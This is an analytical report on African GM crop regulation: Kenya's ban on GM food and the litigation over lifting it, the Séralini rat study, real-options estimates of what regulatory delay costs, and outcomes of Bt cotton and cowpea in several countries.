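The network concludes that overly restrictive rules encourage illegal planting, and that African governments should make theirs more flexible. Experience in Paraguay and Pakistan supports this. Farmers in both countries wanted the crop, the government delayed, and officials eventually legalised what farmers were already growing. China fits this explanation poorly, because illegal varieties spread there after the government had approved legal ones. In India too, unapproved seed covered more than half the Bt cotton area by 2004, two years after the government approved the crop. Demand and weak control of seed sales explain more of the illegal planting in China and India than the strictness of the rules does.

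The choice of countries also favours the network's conclusion. A country whose strict rules kept GM crops out could not have a million hectares of them, so the sample excludes every case in which restriction worked. The study shows that leakage is common among large growers, but it cannot show how often restrictive laws fail.

Farmers also lose some protection when they buy illegal seed. China's approved Bt cotton yielded more and needed less pesticide than the unapproved varieties. Pakistan's first illegal varieties did badly because they did not suit local conditions, and farmers received little advice on managing them.

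Nigeria's seizure in 2026 shows another way to bypass a regulator. The roughly 950 kilograms of unapproved cotton seed that the biosafety agency destroyed in July came from Fiyah Global Concept Limited, allAfrica reported. In March the agency had suspended four GM cotton varieties after allegations that a separate state committee, which registers new crop varieties, had registered them without the agency's approval. The agency also said that field trials of the varieties had gone ahead without its inspections.

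Nigerian farmers already had legal Bt cotton by then, so a ban on the technology cannot explain the breach. One public body apparently let through seed that another had not assessed. The agency traced the seed, destroyed it and penalised the company. It also said the activities had never threatened health or the environment, but it could say this only after the fact because its inspectors had not supervised the trials.

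Kenya tightened its border checks the same month. The acting head of its National Biosafety Authority, Ann Karimi, told customs and plant-health officers to make sure the authority had cleared every GM import before release, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The directive, issued under a 17-year-old law, covers plants, animals, microbes and veterinary vaccines. The authority identified the customs codes of relevant goods and posted officers at ports of entry. Officers cannot tell from a customs code for maize whether a load is GM, so they still need reliable documents or a test.

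### Sharing the assessment

A small agency can save work by sharing an assessment with its neighbours. A regional panel reviews the data once, and each government then decides whether to admit the crop. The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), a trade bloc, began working towards this arrangement after its agriculture ministers raised concerns about GM crops in 2001. *Progress and Challenges for Implementation* (Waithaka, Belay and colleagues, 2015) reports that later studies predicted higher farm incomes from GM cotton and maize and negligible risk to exports to Europe. The studies also found that GM crops could disrupt trade within Africa, where most of the region's maize, cotton and soybean exports go.

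COMESA's common policy has not replaced national decisions. Sudan, Malawi, Ethiopia, Eswatini and Kenya are all members, but each approved Bt cotton separately between 2012 and 2020. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has also pursued shared assessment, yet Nigeria and Ghana approved Bt cowpea three years apart. Shared assessment can help a government that lacks assessors, but it would not have changed much in Tanzania, where ministers opposed the trials, or in Uganda, which has no biosafety law that would let it act on a regional opinion.

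Regulators can also reuse data without a regional body, as when Nigerian evidence supported Burkina Faso's approval of Bt cowpea. Even Tanzania's 2009 regulations directed assessors to consider risk assessments done elsewhere. *The future of agricultural biosafety regulations* (Rubinstein, Garcia-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) introduces a proposal from developers of GM plants to replace repeated national assessments with a single international one. The developers would save money, but the proposal has merit for some of the evidence, such as a protein's structure, which is the same in every country. Gene flow and effects on local insects depend on where farmers grow the crop, so a regulator still needs someone who knows the local plants and insects.

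### Gene-edited crops and Kenya's banana

Several African governments have reduced regulators' workload by narrowing what counts as a GM crop. Gene editing can alter a plant's own DNA without leaving foreign DNA in it. *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* notes that a 2019 amendment put gene editing under Nigeria's biosafety agency. Under guidelines in Nigeria and Kenya, regulators assess gene-edited products case by case and exempt some from GM rules.

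Kenya applied this approach to a banana in 2026. The International Institute of Tropical Agriculture (IITA), a non-profit research centre, had edited banana plants to resist Xanthomonas wilt, a bacterial disease that devastates the crop in East Africa. Laboratories often insert foreign DNA to make such an edit, so whether the plants counted as GM depended on whether any of it remained in them. IITA's *Landmark decision recognizes non-GMO status of gene-edited banana events* (2026) reports that the National Biosafety Authority found no foreign genetic material and ruled that the plants were not GM.

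The banana could then go through the same process as a conventionally bred variety. The authority cleared it for field trials, which IITA will run with Kenya's public agricultural research organisation to measure disease resistance and growth. The ruling spares the developer the full GM procedure and lets the regulator reserve its assessors for plants that do contain foreign DNA. It does not show that the banana works or put it on sale.

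A test for foreign DNA is easier to administer than a full risk assessment, but it does not measure risk directly. Bailey and colleagues argue that most risks come from a plant's traits and how farmers use them, whichever breeding method produced them. Breeding new varieties by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals is more likely than genetic modification to cause unintended genetic changes, yet those varieties face lighter rules. Kenya's exemption also has no effect in South Africa, which still assesses gene-edited plants as GM. A banana that is an ordinary crop in Kenya would need GM approval there.

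## Why did Kenya's temporary ban last so long?

Kenya had a biosafety law and a working regulator before it banned GM food, so a lack of regulatory capacity doesn't explain the ban. The president assented to the Biosafety Act in February 2009, and by 2012 the National Biosafety Authority had regulations on laboratory work, release into the environment, trade and labelling. On 8 November 2012 the cabinet bypassed this system and directed the public health minister to use public health law to prohibit the open growing of GM crops and imports of GM food and animal feed. The prohibition was to last until a review of the science on long-term health effects, according to the Kenya Court of Appeal's *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025). Almost fourteen years later, Kenya was still keeping out GM maize.

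### The rat study

Beth Mugo, the minister, recommended the ban after citing a French study that linked GM food to cancer in rats, allAfrica reports. The Kenya Medical Research Institute supported its findings. A team led by Gilles-Eric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen, had published the study on 19 September, seven weeks before the cabinet's decision.

The team tested one product, NK603 maize, which tolerates the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup. *Republished study* (Séralini, Clair and colleagues, 2014) describes how they divided 100 male and 100 female rats into groups of ten. For each sex, one group ate ordinary maize and drank plain water. Three groups ate GM maize as 11, 22 or 33 per cent of their diet, and three ate the same proportions of GM maize grown with Roundup. The last three ate ordinary maize and drank water containing Roundup. The experiment lasted two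 years, equivalent to about 65 years of human life according to *A Closer Look at GE Corn Findings* (Nicole, 2012). Monsanto's feeding trial of the same maize had lasted 90 days.

The team reported that treated female rats died two to three times as often as untreated ones, that treated males had more liver and kidney damage, and that large tumours appeared earlier in treated rats. The paper's photographs of rats with enormous tumours drew wide attention. Journalists who wanted early access to the paper had to agree not to contact third parties before publication, so they could not ask other scientists about it.

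The table shows how many of the ten females in each treated group developed mammary tumours. In the untreated group, five of the ten did.

| Treatment | Lowest dose | Middle dose | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM maize | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| GM maize grown with Roundup | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Ordinary maize, Roundup in the water | 9 | 10 | 9 |

The Sprague-Dawley rats that the team used often develop tumours in old age. When half the untreated animals have tumours, a difference of two or three rats between groups of ten can easily arise by chance. The European Union's food safety authority concluded that the groups were too small to separate an effect of treatment from chance (EFSA, 2012). The largest differences were in rats that had eaten no GM maize, so if the tumour figures showed a danger, it was more likely to come from the weedkiller than from the genetic modification.

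Séralini and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to test for long-term toxicity, not cancer, for which the usual protocol has 50 rats per group. They also pointed out that Monsanto had used the same strain and analysed blood and urine from the same number of rats per group. This is a fair criticism of Monsanto's trial, because 90 days is too short to reveal a harm that develops slowly. But it gives little support to the tumour results, because age-related tumours are a much bigger problem in a two-year experiment than in a 90-day one.

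In October 2012, EFSA had judged the study too poor for use in risk assessment and asked Séralini's team for more information. Séralini refused to provide any until EFSA disclosed the basis of its own assessment of the maize and the weedkiller, according to AFP (2012), and his research group listed almost 200 scientists who backed the work. Kenya's cabinet acted after European assessors had rejected the study but before they had finished reviewing it. A short pause was defensible while that argument continued, but the cabinet banned every GM food, including Bt crops that the rats had never eaten, because of an experiment on one herbicide-tolerant maize.

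A year later the journal's editor decided to retract the paper. He found no fraud but considered the results inconclusive, according to the retraction notice reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Controversial Seralini GMO-rats paper to be retracted* (2013). The authors objected that inconclusive results are not a recognised ground for retraction, and that the journal had put someone from Monsanto in charge of its biotechnology papers. Retraction Watch also thought the paper did not meet the usual criteria for retraction, though it read the notice as an admission that the journal should never have published the paper. Another journal republished the study in June 2014, with an editor's note that this was not an endorsement. None of this affected the ban, because the cabinet had made lifting it depend on a review of the science in general.

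### A review the public never saw

Mugo appointed a task force under Professor Kihumbu Thairu to review the health and environmental effects of GM crops, Kenya's capacity to regulate them, and other countries' policies. The task force gave its report to the government in 2014. The government has never published it, and the ban continued for another eight years.

The ban had a weak exit condition. The cabinet set no deadline for the review and did not specify what finding would be enough to lift the ban. It also did not require anyone to publish the report or make a decision once it arrived, so a minister who preferred to avoid the subject could leave the ban in place by doing nothing. The Biosafety Authority could not end the ban by approving a crop, because the cabinet had imposed the ban under public health law. The government could still make exceptions, and it approved Bt cotton in 2019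 or 2020 while the ban was in place.

People have also disagreed about the condition for lifting the ban. If the condition was only to hold a review, Kenya met it in 2014. But Nation's *Activists praise court ruling against GMOs, call for alternative farming methods* reports a lawyer's view that the ban stands until Kenya has enough evidence that GM foods are not a danger to public health. That condition is much harder to meet, and impossible if it requires proof that no harm will ever appear.

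On 3 October 2022 the cabinet of the new president, William Ruto, lifted the ban on growing and importing GM crops. Kenya was facing severe drought and hunger, and allAfrica reports that the price of a 90-kilogram bag of maize reached 6,000 shillings that year. The government was also under pressure from the United States, which had complained in April that the ban was restricting American exports.

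The cabinet said it was lifting the ban "in accordance with the recommendation of the Task Force", whose report was unpublished. Either the report recommended lifting the ban and governments had ignored it for eight years, or it recommended something more cautious and the cabinet misdescribed it. Publishing the report would have shown which was true, and might have weakened some of the lawsuits that followed.

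### Five petitions in two courts

Nine days after the cabinet's decision, the Biosafety Authority approved a Bt maize for growing and for use as food. Kenya's public agricultural research organisation (KALRO) and the African Agricultural Technology Foundation had applied in 2015. The day after the approval, a lawyer, Paul Mwangi, filed the first petition against the decision to lift the ban. The Kenya Peasants League, a farmers' movement, and a group of citizens in the town of Kitale also sued the government. The High Court later joined these cases to a 2015 petition by farmers who already feared that the government would lift the ban.

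The fifth petition came from the Law Society of Kenya. It went to the Environment and Land Court, a separate court of equal rank.

| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2012 | Cabinet prohibits GM crops and food imports | Ban begins |
| 2014 | Task force reports | None |
| 3 October 2022 | Cabinet lifts the ban | Regulators may approve GM maize |
| 15 December 2022 | High Court extends interim orders | Lifting suspended |
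| 12 October 2023 | Environment and Land Court rejects the Law Society's case | None yet, as the High Court's orders continue |
| 7 November 2024 | High Court strikes out the other petitions | Interim orders lapse |
| 7 March 2025 | Court of Appeal grants an injunction | Lifting suspended again |

In December 2022 Justice Mugure Thande of the High Court invoked the precautionary principle and kept the lifting of the ban suspended until the court had heard expert witnesses on the effects of GM products. The Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal to suspend her orders, arguing that GM crops would improve food security and make animal feed cheaper. Genetic Literacy Project reports that the judges refused.

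The High Court never heard the expert evidence that Thande wanted. In June 2023 she declined to combine the Law Society's petition with those of the Peasants League and others, because they sought different remedies and neither the High Court nor the Environment and Land Court had the power to hear them all. The Environment and Land Court then decided the Law Society's case separately. In November 2024 another High Court judge, Lawrence Mugambi, held that this judgment had already settled the dispute, and struck out the remaining petitions.

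### The Environment and Land Court's judgment

In *Law Society of Kenya v Attorney General & 3 others* (2023), Justice Oscar Angote of Kenya's Environment and Land Court considered whether the country's laws and institutions could identify and control the risks of GM food, and concluded that they could. He said Kenyans should be confident that "our health and environment are in good hands". He did not decide whether GM food was safe, because he had not been asked to.

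Angote quoted Kenya's statutory definition of the precautionary principle, which is close to the weak form. He then listed four elements of the principle, including the strong form's requirement that whoever proposes an activity bear the burden of proof. On his reading, a regulator that assesses each crop before release already puts precaution into practice. The judgment favoured the government, but KALRO still needed a licence from the environmental authority, based on an environmental impact assessment, before anyone could grow the Bt maize. Angote thought it premature to complain that the licence was missing, since nobody had started growing the crop.

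Angote gave too little weight to the Law Society's complaint that the government had lifted the ban without consulting the public. He found that no law required the cabinet to consult, and noted that it hadn't consulted anyone before imposing the ban in 2012 either. The Biosafety Authority had advertised the Bt maize application and held a public meeting in Nairobi. But a meeting about one type of maize is a poor substitute for a debate about ending a national ban, especially when the cabinet relied on a report that the public could not read. Angote also rejected a separate claim about access to information because the Law Society had never requested the information in writing, which may be correct in law but left the report secret.

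### Who controls the seed?

The petitioners also had objections unrelated to health. David Otieno of the Peasants League told NationofChange that GM crops would not solve food insecurity and would make Kenya more dependent (*Kenya Court of Appeal blocks government's import of GMOs*, 2025). *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs* (Leny, 2026) describes related fears that GM maize could cross with indigenous varieties and change them permanently, and that farmers could be sued if patented genes spread into their fields. Critics also point out that Kenyan farmers already have high-yielding hybrids. Yields remain low because soils are poor and many farmers cannot afford enough fertiliser.

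Kenyan farmers have reason to worry about seed law. Farmer's Weekly's *Kenyan farmers granted reprieve in seed-saving dispute* reports that anyone who sold or exchanged unregistered seed could face a fine of up to a million shillings (about US$7,750) and two years in prison. Fifteen smallholders brought a case, and in November 2025 the High Court in Machakos removed the criminal penalties. The state seed inspectorate then sought to appeal. The penalties applied to conventional seed, but a farmer who knows that swapping maize seed could be a crime will not easily believe that the law would protect her if a patented gene turned up in her crop.

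But a ban on GM crops does not solve this problem. Large companies already have considerable influence in Kenya through hybrid seed and farm chemicals, and the seed law restricted farmers even while the GM ban was in force. The argument about soils and fertiliser justifies spending public money on them first, but not forbidding a seed farmers might want to buy. Cross-pollination gives the petitioners a better reason for a restriction, though it applies much more to growing GM maize than to importing maize meal.

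### Why the Court of Appeal restored the ban

The Peasants League appealed and asked the Court of Appeal to keep GM products out until it had decided the case. To get such an order, an applicant must show that its appeal is arguable and that winning would be worthless without the order. The court also considers the public interest. The League could easily show that its appeal was arguable, because the two High Court judges had taken very different views of whether the cases overlapped.

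On the second, the judges found that the precautionary principle favoured an injunction. The government's side had not disputed that GM organisms are extremely difficult to withdraw, because they reproduce and cross with other varieties. The judges added that nobody could control seed distribution on a large scale once farmers had adopted a crop. Withdrawing it would disrupt food production and trade, and might expose Kenya to claims from patent holders and importers.

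A good argument for delaying the release of GM maize seed is that the court might have no useful remedy if the petitioners won after the seed had spread. Burkina Faso managed to withdraw Bt cotton, but its cotton companies bought the whole crop. Kenya has no such control over maize, which farmers save, swap and eat at home.

The argument is weaker for food. Milled maize cannot be planted, which is why several southern African governments had accepted it in 2002. A later court could therefore stop imports of it without leaving GM plants behind. The injunction nevertheless stopped the government from taking any further action to allow imports of GM crops and food, milled or not. Anyone worried about the health effects of eating GM maize would object to milled grain too, but that concern does not depend on the crop spreading.

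The risk of early planting also seems to have been smaller than the judges assumed. Lawyers for the government's side argued that lifting the ban had only reopened the normal approval process, in which regulators would assess each product. KALRO's maize still needed the environmental licence that Angote had required. Imports were closer to going ahead. Milling MEA's *Kenya strengthens GMO regulations, new rules on animal feed importation* describes the rules on animal feed that the Biosafety Authority issued after the High Court's dismissal. An injunction against planting, with separate conditions for feed and milled grain, would have met the concern about irreversibility while restricting less.

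The judges acknowledged that biotechnology might help with food shortages, but they did not estimate how much harm a delay would do. They expected the delay to be short, and wrote that "a couple of months of sedimentation" was "well worth the wait". They certified the appeal as urgent, gave the parties a few weeks to file documents, and ordered a hearing in the court's second term of 2025. There is no sign of a judgment since. In June 2026, fifteen months after the ruling, Leny still described the injunction as blocking imports. Unlike the 2012 cabinet, the court had set a timetable, but its order did not end the injunction if the timetable slipped.

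### The maize shortage of 2026

Waiting seemed to do little harm in March 2025, because Kenya imported only about 436,000 tonnes of maize that season, roughly a tenth of what it consumed. Then, in June and July 2026, rainfall in much of the grain belt was among the lowest since 1980. In *Dry Weather Decimates Kenyan Harvest*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Gitonga and Kimitei (2026) cut their harvest forecast from 4.5 million tonnes to 2.2 million and expected Kenya to need a record 2.3 million tonnes of imports.

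South Africa was likely to export about 2.5 million tonnes of maize, but most South African maize is GM. Nearby countries with non-GM maize had less to spare. Gitonga and Kimitei forecast exports of 700,000 tonnes from Tanzania, 600,000 from Zambia and 300,000 from Uganda. Together these would fall well short of Kenya's needs, even if no other country bought any. Zambia's surplus was about 1.47 million tonnes, and if it exported all of it, the three countries could just cover the deficit. But Zambia might prefer to keep a reserve in case its next harvest is poor.

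Kenya's millers have tried to work within the ban by asking the government in September 2026 to let them import three million tonnes of non-GM white maize duty-free over nine months, according to Capital FM's *Govt mulls 3mn-tonne duty-free maize import to avert Unga price hikes* (2026). They warned against relying on Tanzania, which can stop its own exports when stocks run low, disrupting shipments of Zambian maize through the country. The agriculture minister, Mutahi Kagwe, said he was considering the request.

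The GM ban is only one barrier to maize imports. American, Brazilian and Argentine maize faces a 50 per cent tariff and is mostly yellow, while Kenyans eat white maize. Many of those calling for change also have a commercial interest. The US Department of Agriculture promotes American farm exports. Sihlobo, who urged Kenya to admit South African maize, is South Africa's presidential envoy on agriculture and chief economist of its agribusiness chamber. But their motives don't affect their main point, that Kenya has excluded a large nearby supplier of white maize in a bad year. The most likely effect is a higher price. By late August maize already cost more than 50,000 shillings a tonne (4,500 shillings a bag), though that was still below the 2022 peak.

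Kenya's Court of Appeal sometimes ends an interim order because of the harm that delay could cause. In October 2026 it lifted one that had blocked a health agreement with the United States since the previous December. The judges reasoned that people who depended on the programme for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment could suffer irreversible harm, allAfrica reports. A court can easily picture patients whose treatment is interrupted, whereas the maize injunction makes flour slightly more expensive for millions of households, few of which will ever hire a lawyer.

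### How courts in South Africa and Ghana handled the same question

South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal also ruled against a GM maize, but on much narrower grounds. In October 2024 it set aside the approval of Monsanto's drought-tolerant maize, ending the African Centre for Biodiversity's nine-year challenge. The judges held that the authorities had accepted the company's safety assurances too readily, despite contrary expert evidence, and had not properly considered whether the maize needed an environmental impact assessment. They used the precautionary principle only to judge how officials had reached this one decision. Farmers could still plant the other GM maize on the market. The authorities also knew what they had done wrong, so they could correct it if they considered the maize again.

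Ghana's High Court took the opposite side in May 2024 and dismissed a lawsuit that the campaign group Food Sovereignty Ghana had filed in 2015. The court found that the group had not proved GM foods were harmful. In Kenya, the Peasants League needed only an arguable appeal and a plausible risk of irreversible harm to stop government action. Part of this difference comes from the stage each case had reached, since Ghana's court was making a final judgment on the evidence, while Kenya's was issuing an interim order to protect its ability to decide later.

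The lawsuit in Ghana took longer than Kenya's litigation has so far, but it delayed the government less. Ghana's regulator approved Bt cowpea in 2022 while the lawsuit was undecided, although farmers did not receive seed until the year the court dismissed it. In Kenya, interim orders held the government back for most of the time the cases were open. Since the cabinet lifted the ban in October 2022, the government has been free to act on that decision for only about six months, about two before the December 2022 order and four between the High Court's dismissal and the Court of Appeal's injunction.

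## What did delay cost, and what did approval deliver?

The Kenyan judges who blocked GM maize in 2025 did not estimate the losses the delay would cause, but economists have tried to do so for such delays. A government may be unable to take back a harmful crop once it has approved it, but farmers have smaller harvests every season that it holds up a useful one. Most estimates of these lost harvests are projections made before African farmers had grown the crop.

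### Why waiting can be worth money

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a project should go ahead whenever its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. This rule leaves out the possibility of deciding later with better information. Demont, Wesseler and Tollens illustrate the problem in *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops* with the example of a farmer considering a switch to herbicide-tolerant sugar beet. The farmer needs a new planting machine, which costs €1,600 after selling the old one. The expected gain is €200 a year for ever, worth €2,000 today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. Buying the machine now therefore seems to bring a profit of €400.

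Now suppose the gain depends on the price of sugar beet. In a year, the farmer will learn whether the gain is €300 or €100 a year, and the two are equally likely. At €100 a year, the switch is worth €1,000, which is less than the machine cost, and nobody will want to buy the machine second-hand. A farmer who waits can choose to buy only if the gain is €300. The expected profit from waiting is €636, even after losing a year of gains, so waiting is worth €236 more than buying now. Waiting would add no value if the farmer could resell the machine for what it cost, or would learn nothing new during the year.

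Some benefits are irreversible too. A farmer who sprays less insecticide avoids lasting damage to her health, and keeps that benefit even if she later gives up the Bt seed. In the sugar-beet example, a one-off grant of €500 for switching raises the profit from buying now to €900 and the profit from waiting to only €864, so the farmer should buy now. Wesseler (2009) argues in *The Santaniello theorem of irreversible benefits* that such benefits favour introducing GM crops sooner.

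Economists can count a cost as irreversible even when a biologist would call the change that caused it reversible. If insects evolve resistance to a Bt crop, for example, they may become susceptible again after farmers stop growing it, but the harvests lost in the meantime are still an irreversible cost. Hanson, in *Comment on Demont, Wesseler and Tollens*, complains that it isn't clear whether the three economists mean lasting effects on health and nature or the influence of such effects on the decision. The complaint is fair, because a permanent ecological change may cost farmers much less than a temporary one.

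### How much irreversible harm should a regulator tolerate?

Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen (2007), in *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)*, apply this reasoning to a regulator deciding on GM maize. Regulators can make a reasonable guess at a crop's effect on yields, but they know much less about the cost of, say, gene flow. The rule therefore doesn't ask them to estimate the irreversible cost directly. It gives the largest irreversible cost, I*, at which approving the crop now would still be better than waiting:

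I* = R + W ÷ [b / (b − 1)]

W is the crop's net reversible benefit, such as higher farm income, and R is its irreversible benefit. The term b / (b − 1) is called the hurdle rate and is always greater than 1. It depends on three quantities:

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the risk-free discount rate and σ is the volatility of the benefits, or how much they vary from year to year. The convenience yield, δ, is the risk-adjusted discount rate minus the expected growth rate of the benefits. It roughly measures what society gives up by waiting. The formula assumes that the benefits move randomly around a trend, much as financial economists assume share prices do when they value an option to buy shares.

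A hypothetical crop has a reversible benefit of US$100 million, no irreversible benefit, a discount rate of 8 per cent and a convenience yield of 4 per cent.

| Volatility | b | Hurdle rate | Largest tolerable irreversible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.56 | 2.78 | US$36 million |
| 40% | 1.28 | 4.56 | US$22 million |

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the acceptable limit would be US$100 million. If the crop also prevented US$5 million of lasting harm from insecticides, both limits in the table would rise by the same amount.

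*Introducing a Genetically Modified Banana in Uganda* (Kikulwe, Wesseler and Falck-Zepeda, 2008) was the first study to use the rule in a developing country. USAID's Program for Biosafety Systems helped fund it. The study examined a cooking banana designed to resist black Sigatoka, a fungal leaf disease that can halve yields, and estimated that Uganda was forgoing between US$179 million and US$365 million a year by not growing it. The hurdle rate was close to 1 in most of its calculations, which means that waiting had almost no value. For example, with a risk-adjusted discount rate of 10 per cent and a risk-free rate of 4 per cent, the benefit was US$226 million a year and the tolerable irreversible cost was US$224 million.

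That result depends heavily on the volatility, which the three economists estimated at only 3.3 per cent a year from Uganda's average banana yields between 1980 and 2004. They suspect that the national average smoothed out severe local outbreaks of disease. If the volatility were 20 per cent, the same formula would give a hurdle rate of about 1.33 and a tolerable cost of about US$170 million. Demont and his co-authors found hurdle rates between 1.25 and 3.69 for sugar beet in European countries.

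A deeper problem is that the volatility measures variation in the benefits, whereas most of the public argument is about costs that nobody can estimate. A regulator who knew nothing about gene flow could still get a hurdle rate near 1, because harvests of ordinary bananas had been steady. The formula also assumes that information arrives with time. Regulators can observe crop prices whether or not anyone plants the new variety, but they can learn its yields on ordinary farms only if farmers grow it. Kenya's long ban, for example, produced little of the information that might have justified it.

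The rule still helps show who has a reason to be cautious. In Uganda the tolerable cost was about US$43 a year for each household in the country, but US$150 for each household that grew bananas. For European sugar beet, Demont and his co-authors put the benefit at about one euro per household. A European who felt even slightly uneasy about the crop could reasonably reject it, but a Ugandan banana grower with the same unease would lose much more by rejecting a modified crop.

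### Estimates of the cost of delay

*Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a 2017 paper by Wesseler and three other researchers, estimates the benefits that five countries would lose by delaying one crop each: Bt cowpea in Benin, Niger and Nigeria, Bt maize in Kenya, and disease-resistant banana in Uganda. The benefits include higher incomes for farmers, lower prices for consumers and less stunting (children being too short for their age because of poor health or nutrition). The lower and upper figures in the table come from two ways of estimating how much extra food would reduce stunting.

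| Country and crop | One-year delay, US$ million | Ten-year delay, US$ million |
|---|---|---|
| Benin, cowpea | 2.0–2.4 | 17–20 |
| Niger, cowpea | 14.8–14.9 | 124–126 |
| Nigeria, cowpea | 33–47 | 279–392 |
| Kenya, maize | 22–50 | 184–419 |
| Uganda, banana | 57–97 | 479–819 |

The researchers assumed that adoption would level off at 40 per cent after 20 years and used a discount rate of 4 per cent. They took yield gains of 12.5 per cent for cowpea and 20 per cent for banana from earlier studies, and valued each case of stunting at US$1,000 in lost productivity. Few of these numbers are extreme. The 40 per cent adoption ceiling, for example, is far below the share of South African maize land planted with GM seed.

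They also estimated that a one-year delay to Bt cowpea would cause between 100 and 3,000 deaths in Nigeria. Adopting GM maize in 2006 could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives in Kenya, and adopting the banana in 2007 could have saved between 500 and 5,500 in Uganda. Wageningen University's press release, *Unjustified delays in approving biotech crops take thousands of lives* (2017), presents the deaths as fact in its headline, though its text calls them theoretical.

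The researchers estimated these deaths by converting extra harvest into extra calories, and calories into malnutrition and death, so an error at any step carries through to the result. The estimates for Nigeria span a thirtyfold range, which shows how imprecise the method is. The nutrition estimate also has Nigerians eating a quarter more cowpea, twice the assumed increase in yield. On the other hand, it counts only calories and ignores protein, which is a large part of cowpea's value to a malnourished child.

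The dates are a bigger problem, because the loss from a delay depends on when the crop could otherwise have reached farmers. The Ugandan figure assumes that farmers could have had the Sigatoka-resistant banana in 2007. But scientists planted the first 200 plantlets in a confined field trial on 30 November of that year, and Kikulwe and his co-authors wrote a few months later that nobody yet knew how the plants would perform locally. Uganda can't have lost thousands of lives by not releasing a plant in 2007 that scientists had only begun to test. In 2017 Wesseler's team contacted several experts and could not establish what had become of the banana.

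Kenya's starting date is also uncertain. The 2017 paper uses 2006, the maize project's original target for reaching farmers. *Genetically Modified Crops in Kenya*, by Kovak, Ochugboju and colleagues, puts the earliest realistic date thirteen years later, at 2019, though both groups of researchers favour the technology.

Kovak and colleagues estimate that five-year delays to three crops may have cost Kenyan farmers and consumers US$157 million. Of this, US$67 million comes from Bt maize, US$1.2 million from Bt cotton and US$89 million from a potato that resists late blight. The potato was still in development, so its delay was hypothetical. Without the potato, the total is about US$68 million, or US$14 million a year, which is roughly 25 US cents a year for each Kenyan. This is a real loss in a poor country, but it is less than half the full estimate.

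The organisations behind the estimate include the African Agricultural Technology Foundation and ISAAA AfriCenter, which develop or promote the crops, but their figures are not especially high. Kovak and colleagues' figure for maize works out at about US$13 million a year, while the 2017 paper puts Kenya's loss from a single year without Bt maize at almost US$19 million, excluding any effect on malnutrition. The full version of the report, Alliance for Science's *Genetically modified crops in Kenya* (2024), gives a wide range for the total benefits from Bt maize, from US$33 million to US$445 million.

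Kovak and colleagues estimate that Kenya would have harvested 194,000 more tonnes of maize in 2024 if farmers had started growing the Bt crop in 2019. That is a quarter of what Kenya imported in 2022, but only about 8 per cent of the 2.3 million tonnes forecasters expected it to need from abroad after the failed rains of 2026. The potato's effect on poverty looks smaller still. *Ex ante economic impact assessment of the 3R-gene potato in Kenya* projects that it would lift 3,063 people out of poverty.

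Slow research and slow adoption by farmers can delay a crop's benefits, as slow regulators can. *Opportunities for Orphan Crops*, which covers African staples that seed companies have mostly neglected, reports projections that a five-year delay would reduce a crop's benefits by 23 to 38 per cent. For virus-resistant cassava in Uganda, a five-year delay in research and approval reduces the annual rate of return from 98 to 36 per cent. A five-year delay in adoption after approval, perhaps because there is not enough planting material, reduces it to 46 per cent. A government that sped up approval would therefore lose much of the gain if a shortage of planting material then delayed adoption.

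### Burkina Faso: good yields, short fibres

Burkina Faso offers the best African evidence of what an approval can cost. Farmers began growing Bt cotton commercially in 2008, and within six years it covered most of the country's cotton land. Surveys found that it yielded about a fifth more than conventional cotton. Farmers also sprayed about twice a season, down from six times.

The cotton companies, which had to sell the fibre, did worse. The fibre was shorter and made up a smaller part of each tonne of cotton that farmers delivered. This was probably due to the breeding process rather than the insect-killing gene itself. Breeders had transferred the gene by crossing an American variety with local ones, and if they stop after too few rounds of crossing, some of the American plant's other traits remain.

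The companies began to withdraw the seed in the 2015/16 season and demanded 48.3 billion CFA francs, then about US$84 million, from Monsanto. The two sides settled in 2017 by dividing royalties that the companies had withheld. The demand was a negotiating position and ignored what farmers had earned from better harvests, but it is of the same order as the US$68 million loss that Kovak and colleagues attribute to Kenya's delays with maize and cotton. Neither figure comes from a neutral party. Together they suggest that approving a badly bred variety can cost about as much as delaying a good one for years.

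A stricter biosafety review might not have helped, because short fibre is not a safety problem but a matter for variety registration or the companies themselves. The loss was also reversible, since it ended when the companies replaced the seed. Under the real-options rule, it would count as a reduction in W rather than an irreversible cost.

The news site Ashenews reports that the country's newly approved Bt hybrids should produce fibre of the length buyers want. The companies will know whether they do after processing a few harvests.

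### Small farms in South Africa and Nigeria

South Africa's large commercial farms provide the simplest evidence that GM seed can be profitable. Their owners can buy conventional maize seed, yet most choose GM seed every year and pay extra for it. The country's smallholders have had less consistent results.

On the Makhathini Flats, a poor farming district in KwaZulu-Natal, smallholders began planting Bt cotton in 1998. Within about four seasons, roughly nine in ten of the district's cotton growers were using it. Early surveys found higher yields and less spraying, and supporters around the world cited Makhathini as proof that GM crops suited poor farmers. But the growers relied on a single company to lend them money for seed and buy their harvest. When a second buyer arrived, many growers sold to it and left their loans unpaid. The first company stopped lending, and most of the farmers gave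 up cotton because they couldn't borrow money for seed, even though the Bt gene still worked.

Bt maize has a different drawback for smallholders because it pays only when stem borers are numerous. In a season with few borers, a farmer spends more on seed and harvests about the same amount. A large farm can treat the extra cost as insurance, but a family with no savings may not be able to afford it.

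Nigeria's Bt cowpea avoids some of these problems. Monsanto donated the gene, and farmers can save the seed because cowpea mostly pollinates itself. The crop's developers say that it yields about 20 per cent more and needs two sprays a season instead of about eight. Human Progress reports that farmers like it and that it should add US$336 million to the Nigerian economy over 25 years. That is about US$13 million a year, less than half of the US$28 million in lost income and higher prices that the 2017 paper attributes to one year of delay. The two figures come from different methods, and they can't both be close to right. The developers had hoped for approval by 2017 and got it in 2019, so on the paper's figures the wait cost Nigeria less than US$95 million, and possibly much less.

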